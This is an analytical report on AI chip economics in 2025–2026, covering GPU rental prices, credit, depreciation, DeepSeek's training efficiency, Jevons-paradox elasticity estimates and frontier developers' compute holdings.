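| --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | |
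| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
| July 2025 | 1.70–2.00 | 2.79 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | |

The middle of the contract range fell 44 percent, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026 and $2.40 in April. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as Nvidia delivered more Blackwell chips. The April figure was still about a fifth lower than in early 2023, though some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years before.

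Other chips followed a similar path. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, says in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents for all chips fell in 2025, and that A100, H100 and B200 rents then rose 15 to 20 percent in the first part of 2026. Ornn, another price-data company, found that short-term A100 rents rose 20 percent between March and September. Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose much faster. Tunguz reports that they went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later on Ornn's index, while the B200's premium over the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80. This implies that H200 rents rose 55 percent, from $2.03 to $3.15.

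EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied late-November rents of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300.

The last three look too high to represent the whole market. An H200 is an H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed, yet its implied rent was more than twice the H100's after jumping 14.7 percent in a week. The B300 figure is even harder to believe. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts the asking price of a B300, including its share of the server, at $68,035, while a year's rent at $10.85 an hour comes to $95,000. The rent would cover the purchase price in under nine months, before running costs. These rents probably come from a small number of short, urgent rentals.

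### Why the indexes disagree

In spring 2026, Ornn's B200 index more than doubled to $4.95, while an anonymous website's listed price for the same chip fell from $6.66 to $5.88, according to GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026).

Ornn's index uses only completed transactions, according to FX News Group's *ICE, Ornn plan to launch GPU compute futures contracts*. GPU Markets tracks advertised prices. Sellers can advertise any price they like, and the chips that stay listed are the ones nobody has taken. The gap between the two series also shrank from over $4 to about $1. Both movements could be real, but demand is not collapsing if customers are paying twice as much as they did six weeks earlier.

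The same problem affects the H100. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals from neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price came from 36 listings, while the index gave more weight to larger deals. Customers who rent many chips usually get a discount, so some of the 29 percent gap is to be expected.

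SemiAnalysis's two H100 price series differ for another reason. The composite index uses prices collected every hour and gives the large clouds more weight. It stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026. The contract series, which comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, rose 38 percent between October and March.

Providers rarely change the price of on-demand chips, which customers rent by the hour without a contract. When demand rises, the chips are booked up first, and the price may jump months later. SemiAnalysis recorded on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, so customers often couldn't rent at the posted price. Most rental business is done under private contracts of six months or more, so the survey is the better guide to this period. But the survey isn't neutral, because SemiAnalysis checks it against deals the firm helps to arrange,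 and many respondents have chips to rent out.

Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page lists separate neocloud and hyperscaler indexes for the H100 and A100, so the two kinds of seller aren't mixed. When CF Benchmarks (2026) published the method for its own H100 index in July, it noted that no single reference price was widely established. The choice of index will matter more if people start trading contracts based on it. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that CME, the Chicago exchange, planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents from October.

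### Whether tight credit explains high rents

A rival explanation for higher rents, from November 2026, is that lenders now advance less money when chips are the collateral. Companies that can't borrow enough to buy chips have to rent them, which pushes up rents even if AI use doesn't grow.

A server with eight B300s costs about $544,000. If lenders advance 80 percent of the price, a company with $10 million in cash can buy about 92 servers. If they advance 60 percent, it can buy about 46 and has to rent any others it needs.

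But if a neocloud buys the other 46 servers and rents them out, supply in the rental market grows as much as demand, and rents should hardly change. Tight credit raises rents only if those servers stay unsold or a cash-rich company buys them for its own use.

Some evidence suggests that lenders are cautious. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* describes banks that know little about the business and lend mainly when a hyperscaler backs the deal. Nexithon Technologies' *Compute Desk Wants to Give GPU Hours a Price Tape* (2026) adds that lenders have no trusted measure of what compute is worth. Small companies may well struggle to borrow for these reasons, but neither source shows that lenders have become stricter. A credit squeeze in the autumn also could not explain most of the rise, because H100 contract prices had already risen 38 percent by March.

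Expensive memory better explains part of the spring increase. Liu reports in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that a shortage of memory chips quickly pushed up the price of Nvidia servers. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because the returns no longer looked good enough. This kept chips off the rental market, which would have raised rents even if demand had not changed.

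Between March and September 2026, the A100 capacity that providers listed grew 13 percent, and the share of it that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 percent, according to Ornn. The number of A100s rented therefore grew 37 percent (1.13 × 90 ÷ 74 = 1.37), while the rental price rose 20 percent. Supply problems alone would have raised the price but reduced the number rented, so customers wanted more A100s at any given price. Some of them may have been companies that couldn't afford a newer chip. Ornn tracks only on-demand rentals, so some of the growth could also be chips coming off longer contracts.

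Better data on lending and use would settle the matter. The table shows what each explanation predicts if rents keep rising.

| Measure | Growing use of AI | Tight credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work done on rented chips | Grows | Grows only as work moves from owned chips |
| New renters | Companies with more customers | Companies that planned to buy |
| Share of the price that lenders advance | Steady | Falls before rents rise |
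| Prices of used chips | Rise with rents | Lag behind rents, because few can pay |
| New servers | Sell out | Some stay unsold |

Used-chip prices are the easiest of these to watch. Hashrate Index lists refurbished H100s at $30,750 each, including a share of the server. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented all year brings in $24,000, so it would repay its price in about 15 months, not counting running costs. That looks like a bargain, so something must be stopping investors from buying more of them. It could be a lack of credit, a lack of data center space, or the expectation that rents will soon fall, but we can't tell which from a single month's prices.

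The credit explanation fits the unsold servers that The Information reported, but not the falling rents. Together, the two would mean that supply had caught up with demand at current prices. EconoTimes' figures for late November support this only for the B300, whose rental price fell 5.7 percent in a week while prices for the other three chips rose.

Export controls may have caused some of the surplus. EconoTimes reported at the same time that Nvidia had told its partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Sellers have had only a few weeks to find other buyers for those servers. If H100 rents also fall in early 2027 and servers are still unsold, it will be hard to argue that chips are scarce.

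### Idle, stored and hoarded chips

Many AI chips sit unused, which is odd if chips are so scarce. In *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, Sherman (2026) contrasts ordinary companies that have unused chips with startups that can't get compute.

The 95 percent figure comes from an opinion piece, and it can overstate how much capacity is spare. A company that uses a server for eight hours a week leaves it idle 95 percent of the time, but still needs it for those eight hours. It also can't easily rent the server out, because the machine is inside the company's network, next to its data. So ordinary companies can have idle chips even while there is a shortage in the cloud.

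The idle chips are still a sign of weak demand within those companies, which bought chips before they had steady work for them. They could also reduce future sales, because the same work would need only a tenth as many chips if it moved to shared cloud chips that were busy half the time.

The largest estimate of unused chips comes from Ed Zitron, who argued in September 2026 that more than $200 billion of GPUs were in storage. Slow installation could explain that much storage even if no one bought more chips than they needed. At Nvidia's sales rate in the six months to July 2026, $200 billion is between seven and eight months of data center revenue. Epoch AI's range for the delay between sale and use goes up to six months, so Zitron's figure would require either a somewhat longer delay or a six-month delay plus modest stockpiling. Nvidia's revenue also includes networking equipment, so $200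 billion of GPUs alone would mean an even longer delay.

Sean (2026), in *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power*, reports that the cloud company CoreWeave was running only about 1.7 of its 4.6 contracted gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave may not have bought the hardware for the other 2.9 gigawatts yet, so the gap is not evidence of idle chips. That hardware would cost about $75 billion, at $26 billion per gigawatt. Customers for this capacity are prepaying about $9 billion to help build it, which suggests that the delay comes from slow construction rather than weak demand. However, CoreWeave's interest bill is four times its operating income, so the plan depends on its lenders.

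Rents reflect scarcity only among running chips, because chips that aren't running yet can't be rented. By Epoch AI's estimates, turning on every chip that was sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 would have immediately raised supply by 25 to 67 percent. With an elasticity of 1, rents would have fallen by 20 to 40 percent, enough to reverse most or all of the rise in H100 contract rents up to March 2026. In practice, new sales replace the chips that owners install, so the backlog would reach the market all at once only if construction sped up or chip sales slowed down.

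Construction may speed up soon. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in advanced construction for delivery in 2027. Hardware worth $200 billion would fill roughly 8 gigawatts of that. If owners are short only of buildings and power, the stored chips should go into use in 2027. If chips stay in storage while finished, powered buildings are available, that would be good evidence for Zitron's view that companies bought them on speculation.

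Some hoarded chips are running. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that customers with on-demand chips kept them even after prices rose, because they feared they wouldn't get them back. AI developers also renewed their rentals of H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips off the market. A few renters sublet part of their clusters, so they evidently had more chips than they needed at the time.

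Nobody has measured how much of the shortage comes from hoarding, and the hoarding could reverse quickly. Suppose customers hold 100,000 chips, need 90,000, and keep the other 10,000 just in case. When they stop worrying about getting chips later, those 10,000 return to the market while supply is already improving. Rents would then fall faster than changes in use alone would explain, just as they rose too fast when customers were hoarding.

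### How long a chip earns money

A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the chip's expected life in its accounts, a practice called depreciation. A $40,000 chip costs about $6,700 a year if the owner expects it to last six years and $13,300 if the owner expects three. Assuming a longer life makes the owner look more profitable now but risks a large loss later.

The investor Michael Burry argues that AI chips lose value faster than companies assume in their accounts, because better chips arrive about every two years. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026), the rising rents of older GPUs show the opposite.

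Rental prices partly support both views. An owner who rented out an H100 on three successive one-year contracts, signed in late 2023, late 2024 and late 2025, would have earned about $2.98, $2.00 and $1.72 an hour. The first two years would have brought in about $43,600, more than Hashrate Index's asking price of $40,555 for a new H100 with its share of the server. But the third contract paid 42 percent less than the first, so before the 2026 shortage rents were falling about as fast as Burry's argument implies.

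The A100 is the best evidence that AI chips can stay useful for a long time. Nvidia announced it in 2020, and in September 2026 customers were renting 90 percent of the A100 capacity that Ornn tracks. Nvidia kept selling the A100 for years, so many of the chips are less than six years old, but a six-year life no longer looks unrealistic.

Prices for longer contracts give an idea of what the market expects next. Ornn estimates rents for contracts of different lengths. A five-year H100 contract costs 59.8 percent of the one-month rate per hour, and a three-year contract 68.2 percent. If each contract price is the average of the expected rents in its years, the average for the fourth and fifth years is

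(5 × 59.8 − 3 × 68.2) ÷ 2 ≈ 47 percent of the one-month rate.

| Chip | Five-year price | Implied rent in years four and five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 60% | 47% |
| H200 | 44% | 33% |
| B200 | 54% | 31% |
| B300 | 54% | 43% |

*Percentages of the one-month rate, from Ornn's marks of August and September 2026.*

On these estimates, an H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour today would bring in about $1.30 an hour in 2030. That would easily cover its electricity. Colossus needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip in early 2025, which costs 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip could therefore keep earning money after its design is eight years old, though no longer enough to justify its original price.

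Rents for newer chips have further to fall because they include a larger scarcity premium. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 some customers were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later. By August, Ornn's estimates for long contracts were well below the one-month rate for every chip except the A100. These are analysts' estimates, not binding offers, but they suggest that the market expects the shortage to ease within a few years.

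How long an old chip stays in use also depends on whether power or new chips are scarcer. Compute per watt improves by about 40 percent a year, so a chip four years newer does almost four times as much work with the same electricity. An owner with no spare power therefore has a reason to replace a working H100, while one who has spare power but can't get new chips will keep it running. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the shortage could move from data centers to chips in 2027, which would keep old chips in use longer and delay the losses that Burry expects.

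## What DeepSeek and later efficiency gains changed

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion of market value. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had released models close to the best American ones and reported a training cost of only $5.6 million, so investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Chip buying has kept growing since then, including through the efficiency gains of 2026. It is harder to tell whether those gains added to demand for chips, because models were improving at the same time.

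### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek published its methods in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5 percent, for each token. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the router chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token, in addition to one expert that every token uses.

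The experts run on different chips, so a heavily used expert can keep one chip busy while others sit idle. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable score that affects how often the router chooses it. After each training step, the software lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as 16-bit ones. It trained on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. To make up for the slower links, the software sent data between chips while they were still calculating, so the chips spent little time waiting.

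Another method mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. V3 compresses the intermediate results it stores for each conversation and recovers what it needs from the compressed version. This shrinks the stored results by up to 93.3 percent, so the same memory can hold up to 15 times as many conversations.

In January 2025, DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and on mathematics and coding problems a program checked which were right. Each answer's score depended on how it compared with the rest of the group:

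score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

DeepSeek scored each of the model's answers against the average for a group of answers to the same question. The usual method trains a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be, so DeepSeek avoided the computing that network would have needed. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives right answers a score of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones.

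An early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a mathematics competition during this training, while its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. If a model's answers became ten times as long and each token took a third as much compute, each question would take about 3.3 times as much compute as before. R1 made reasoning cheaper, but it also gave people a reason to use more chips per question.

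### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the hours its chips had worked by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Further training after that | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

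The cluster had 2,048 chips, so the initial training took about 54 days. At a rent of $3 per chip per hour, the total cost would have been $8.4 million.

The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3. Over 2.66 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. A competent team can reach that, so there is no need to suppose that DeepSeek used more chips than it reported.

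But the figure covers only one successful run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says it excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". It also excludes salaries and the later training of R1. If the final run took less than half of DeepSeek's spending on research and training compute, as Epoch AI found for other developers, the compute bill for V3 was over $11 million. Buying 2,048 chips would have cost far more, about $63 million at the $30,750 that Hashrate Index lists for a refurbished H100.

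Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million cost of one training run with the entire data center budgets of American companies. The figure had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell. R1 was new in late January, and DeepSeek's free chatbot had just reached the top of Apple's app chart. Investors were probably reacting to the attention DeepSeek was getting as much as to the cost.

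### What followed in 2025

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. DeepSeek was not responsible for most of this drop. Prices relative to quality fell in 2023, held fairly steady through much of 2024 and started falling again when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI had released a reasoning model before DeepSeek released R1.

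The average price customers paid hardly changed. On OpenRouter it stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens throughout 2025. Customers could have bought the same quality for less, but on average they bought better models instead.

Most American developers didn't respond by discounting the models they already sold. Weighted by use, the prices of closed models changed in only 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as its predecessor. In late 2025, however, it cut the price of Opus by 67 percent with version 4.5, according to the data company YipitData.

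Open models cost almost 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, and DeepSeek alone reached 20 percent at its peak. By December, open models' share had fallen back to 25 percent, largely because xAI released a popular closed model for programming.

Open models created new buyers for chips. Once DeepSeek had published V3 and R1, any company with enough GPUs could sell access to the models. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 27 to 90 during 2025. Not all of them entered the market because of DeepSeek, but most sell cheap, capable open models.

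The largest chip buyers raised their spending. Within two weeks of the fall in Nvidia's shares, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from roughly $53 billion the year before, and Amazon announced plans for about $100 billion, up from $83 billion.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data center revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | $35.6 billion | 16% |
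| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | 10% |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | 5% |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 25% |

Revenue growth slowed for two quarters, but lost sales to China can account for the slowdown. In April 2025, the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. Nvidia said it lost $2.5 billion of sales in the April quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. With those sums added back, revenue would have grown 17 percent and then 18 percent, slightly faster than before DeepSeek. In July, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

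### When efficiency raises demand

After the crash, several technology executives and investors cited the Jevons paradox. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines would not save coal. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI tokens, summarises his argument: efficient engines made coal-powered energy cheaper, so more people used it.

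Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose a new method produces e times as much AI work per chip, and competition cuts the price of that work by the same factor. If the elasticity is ε, customers want e^ε times as much work. Each unit of work needs only 1/e as much compute, so the compute they need changes by

e^ε ÷ e = e^(ε−1)

For a method that triples the work each chip can do:

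| Elasticity | Work wanted | Compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.73 times | 0.58 times |
| 1 | 3 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times | 1.73 times |

Economists call the extra use a rebound. In the first row, the rebound cancels part of the saving, but chip demand still falls by 42 percent. Efficiency raises chip demand only in the last row, the outcome Jevons predicted for coal.

Jevons's best example was iron. Scottish ironworks cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so iron output must have grown at least 30-fold. If more efficient coal use had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would have been about 3.1, since 3^2.1 ≈ 10. But Britain was also building railways across the country in those decades, and the builders needed iron at almost any price. The crude estimate of about 3 for AI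 has the same fault, because it also attributes all the growth in use to efficiency.

Nor does a strong rebound mean that growth never ends. British coal output peaked in 1913 and then declined.

The formula also assumes that prices fall exactly as much as costs, and they often don't. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its new model, by about 80 percent, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Yet OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes much smaller engineering gains. One project cut serving costs by 20 percent, and another generated over 15 percent more tokens with the same compute. Even if both gains applied in full to Luna, each chip would do only about 1.4 times as much work, while the price fell fivefold, so chip demand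 would rise at any elasticity above about 0.23. The rest of the cut must have come from other savings or a lower profit margin, and Axios mentions pressure from cheap Chinese open models.

If a company instead keeps the whole saving as profit, its customers see no lower price and have no reason to use more, so it needs fewer chips for the same work, unless it was already turning customers away. During a shortage, an efficiency gain first lets providers serve people who were waiting. If customers want 150 units of work and the chips can produce only 100, an efficiency gain of up to 50 percent frees no chips, even if lower prices don't increase demand.

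### What studies of AI prices have found

The most careful estimate of the price elasticity of demand comes from Demirer and colleagues, who used 32,539 daily observations of open models on OpenRouter. Their first figure, 0.55, is too low because it doesn't account for better models being both more expensive and more popular. When they compared companies selling the same model on the same day, they got 1.11. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, which includes values on both sides of 1, so the result is consistent with either a fall or a rise in chip demand.

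The elasticity for the whole market is almost certainly lower than 1.11. Suppose two companies each sell 50 units of the same model, and one cuts its price by 10 percent. Its sales rise 11 percent, or 5.5 units, but 5 of those come from its rival. Total use grows by half a percent while the average price falls about 5 percent, so the elasticity for the two companies together is about 0.1. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to the cheapest seller automatically, so part of the response doesn't reflect customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues concluded that their results count against a Jevons effect in the short run.

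Lisk (2026), a paper from New York University, analyzed 27 weeks of OpenRouter data with a model of how customers choose between products. The blogger whoisnnamdi found in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that price explains only 18 percent of the variation in a given AI model's use.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes something closer to an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, 2026, customers got 50 percent off two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and the mid-range Terra. OpenAI cut its list prices on July 30, bringing the total reduction to 90 percent for Luna and 60 percent for Terra. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, the top version, which had no discount until August 17, rose 11 percent.

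Rented cloud computing has a longer record. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) reviews three studies of it and notes that nobody seems to have measured demand for the underlying arithmetic.

| Evidence | Elasticity |
| --- | --- |
| Demirer and colleagues, sellers of the same model | 1.11 |
| whoisnnamdi, OpenRouter | about 1 |
| Lisk, OpenRouter products | 0.78 |
| OpenRouter, Luna discount, adjusted for Sol's growth | about 1.1 |
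| OpenRouter, Terra discount, adjusted for Sol's growth | about 1.8 |
| Amazon's early cloud, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Cloud virtual machines, more recent | 0.63–0.94 |
| Cloud machines at spot and fixed prices | about 0.5 |

Most of the response to the price cuts was customers switching models, so the Terra figure is weaker support for Jevons than it looks. About three quarters of the traffic share that Luna and Terra gained came from other developers. OpenAI's traffic nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 percent, so total OpenRouter traffic grew by less than 15 percent (2 × 7.1 ÷ 12.4 = 1.145). Sol, which had no discount, grew 11 percent over the same weeks. The two very large price cuts therefore brought OpenRouter little or no extra use overall.

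All these studies cover responses over days or months, but companies may take years to reorganise work around cheap AI. An insurer, for example, would not redesign its claims department because of a three-week discount. In the six days after the discounts ended, daily use of Luna and Terra was 38 percent higher than during the discount, even though both had become more expensive again, which hints at slower effects. Exponential View's estimate of how token prices affect use implies an elasticity between 1.1 and 1.6, but it is also open to the problem that Jevons had with railways.

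### When models get better and cheaper together

Suppose a new model needs a third as much compute per unit of work as the old one, so it costs a third as much, and use rises ninefold. Chip use has tripled, and the elasticity appears to be 2. But suppose the new model is also better, and would have attracted four times as much use even at the old price.

Then only the remaining factor of 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 is due to the price, and the true elasticity is about 0.74. The better model would have required four times as many chips without the efficiency gain, but now requires only three times as many. Efficiency has therefore cut chip demand by a quarter, even though chip sales have tripled.

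This is why growth after DeepSeek doesn't prove Jevons right. R1 was cheap, but it could also solve problems that earlier open models couldn't, and DeepSeek's app was free. *State of AI* cites the soaring use of cheap, fast models as some evidence of the paradox. But those models also became more capable, so low prices, better capabilities or both could explain their growth.

The calculation is different for training because a developer doesn't buy a fixed kind of work. With a more efficient method, a developer can train the same model for less money or a better model for the same money. The choice depends on how much a better model is worth.

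Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, adds $1 billion to a model's value. A developer should then spend about $434 million on compute, the point at which another dollar adds only a dollar of value. If efficiency triples, the model becomes worth $477 million more, but the best budget is still $434 million, so chip demand doesn't change. If each tenfold increase instead doubles the model's value, tripling efficiency raises the best budget by about 60 percent. And if the developer only needs a model good enough for a fixed purpose, tripling efficiency cuts the compute it needs to a third.

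Developers have mostly acted as if better models were worth a lot more. DeepSeek described its savings as a way to scale up further.

### The gains of 2026

Training efficiency has improved steadily for years, and DeepSeek's methods were one step in that progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), co-written by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, measured it by combining model designs and public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. It found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year.

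Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the compute behind Grok 4, and methods can work very differently at that scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts saves 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. The factor e in the formula therefore varies with scale. A company may gain much more from a discovery if it has a large cluster, which gives it a reason to want one.

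In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence of much faster progress in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for tracking perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on code it had kept out of their training data.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year at first and by 17 percent a year later.

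More compute also lowers perplexity, so a model that predicts text better wasn't necessarily trained more efficiently. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved those problems in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using chips it had stockpiled in the meantime. If that is right, much of the sudden improvement came from using more chips.

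OpenAI's results are consistent with this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in those years came mainly from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a quirk of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small.

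METR's review of Anthropic's research provides better evidence that efficiency is improving faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the review and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. Anthropic redacted much of the most useful evidence.

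If AI agents are finding many of the efficiency gains, that work also uses chips. Token use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month, which suggests that the number of chips needed for this work could become large.

These results could also lead developers to limit training on purpose. Pachocki proposed that they agree on perplexity levels and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief scientist responded on December 4 by publishing the company's own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Under such an agreement, training would have a fixed target, and each efficiency gain would cut the compute needed to reach it. Developers could still use the spare chips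 to serve customers, run reinforcement learning or do research.

### Whether chip buying slowed in 2026

Efficiency gains had not reduced demand for AI chips by the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's data center revenue in the six months to July was about twice the $80 billion of a year earlier, and its total revenue doubled again in the quarter to October. Both periods came after the change that Cotra and Denain date to February. In its post on the July price cuts, OpenAI said that meeting demand would take both additional compute and more productive compute. That summer, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the company's existing demand for 2028 "striking", as quoted by Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*.

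Sales are slow to reflect changes in demand, however, because buyers order chips months in advance. No sales report yet covers the weeks since OpenAI published its curve on November 22. The unsold servers and lower rents reported in late November came too soon after the curve's publication to have resulted from it.

The prices of the most capable models have also risen, whereas a simple Jevons account depends on falling prices. Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship Gemini models had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Customers who pay more for better models are responding to what the models can do, and they will accept a high price if the work is worth more. This growth in demand for chips would probably have happened without any rebound from efficiency gains.

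A rough calculation shows how large that other growth must have been. Since 2024, chipmakers have added about 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Suppose efficiency triples each year, which is generous because the yearly 70 percent fall in the price of AI of a given quality comes partly from cheaper hardware. At an elasticity of 1.5, efficiency alone would raise chip demand 1.73-fold a year, and new customers and abilities would have to raise it only another 1.4-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, which is closer to what the short-run studies suggest for the whole market, they would have to raise demand 4.3-fold a year to produce the same growth in sales. At that lower elasticity, if new customers and abilities stopped adding to demand while efficiency kept tripling, buyers would need 42 percent less compute each year.

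## How developers compete for chips and what scarcity does to them

Dylan Patel (2026) estimates in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that about a third of the AI compute coming online in 2026 goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have to order capacity a year or more before they know how many customers they will have. In early 2026 Anthropic found it had ordered too little, so it rationed customers' usage and rented a data center from a competitor.

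### Who had the compute at the end of 2025

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. Its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its computing capacity grew faster than its electricity supply. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, roughly 17-fold in two years.

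| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That was 38 percent of the worldwide total if 16 million were running at the time, or 51 percent if slow installation meant that only 12 million were. Epoch AI had judged in May that the five developers' share was probably under half.

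The range for Google DeepMind is wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of that went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran the systems that recommend content to users. Meta also divides its compute, with about half going to recommendations and half to frontier AI, according to outside estimates from mid-2025.

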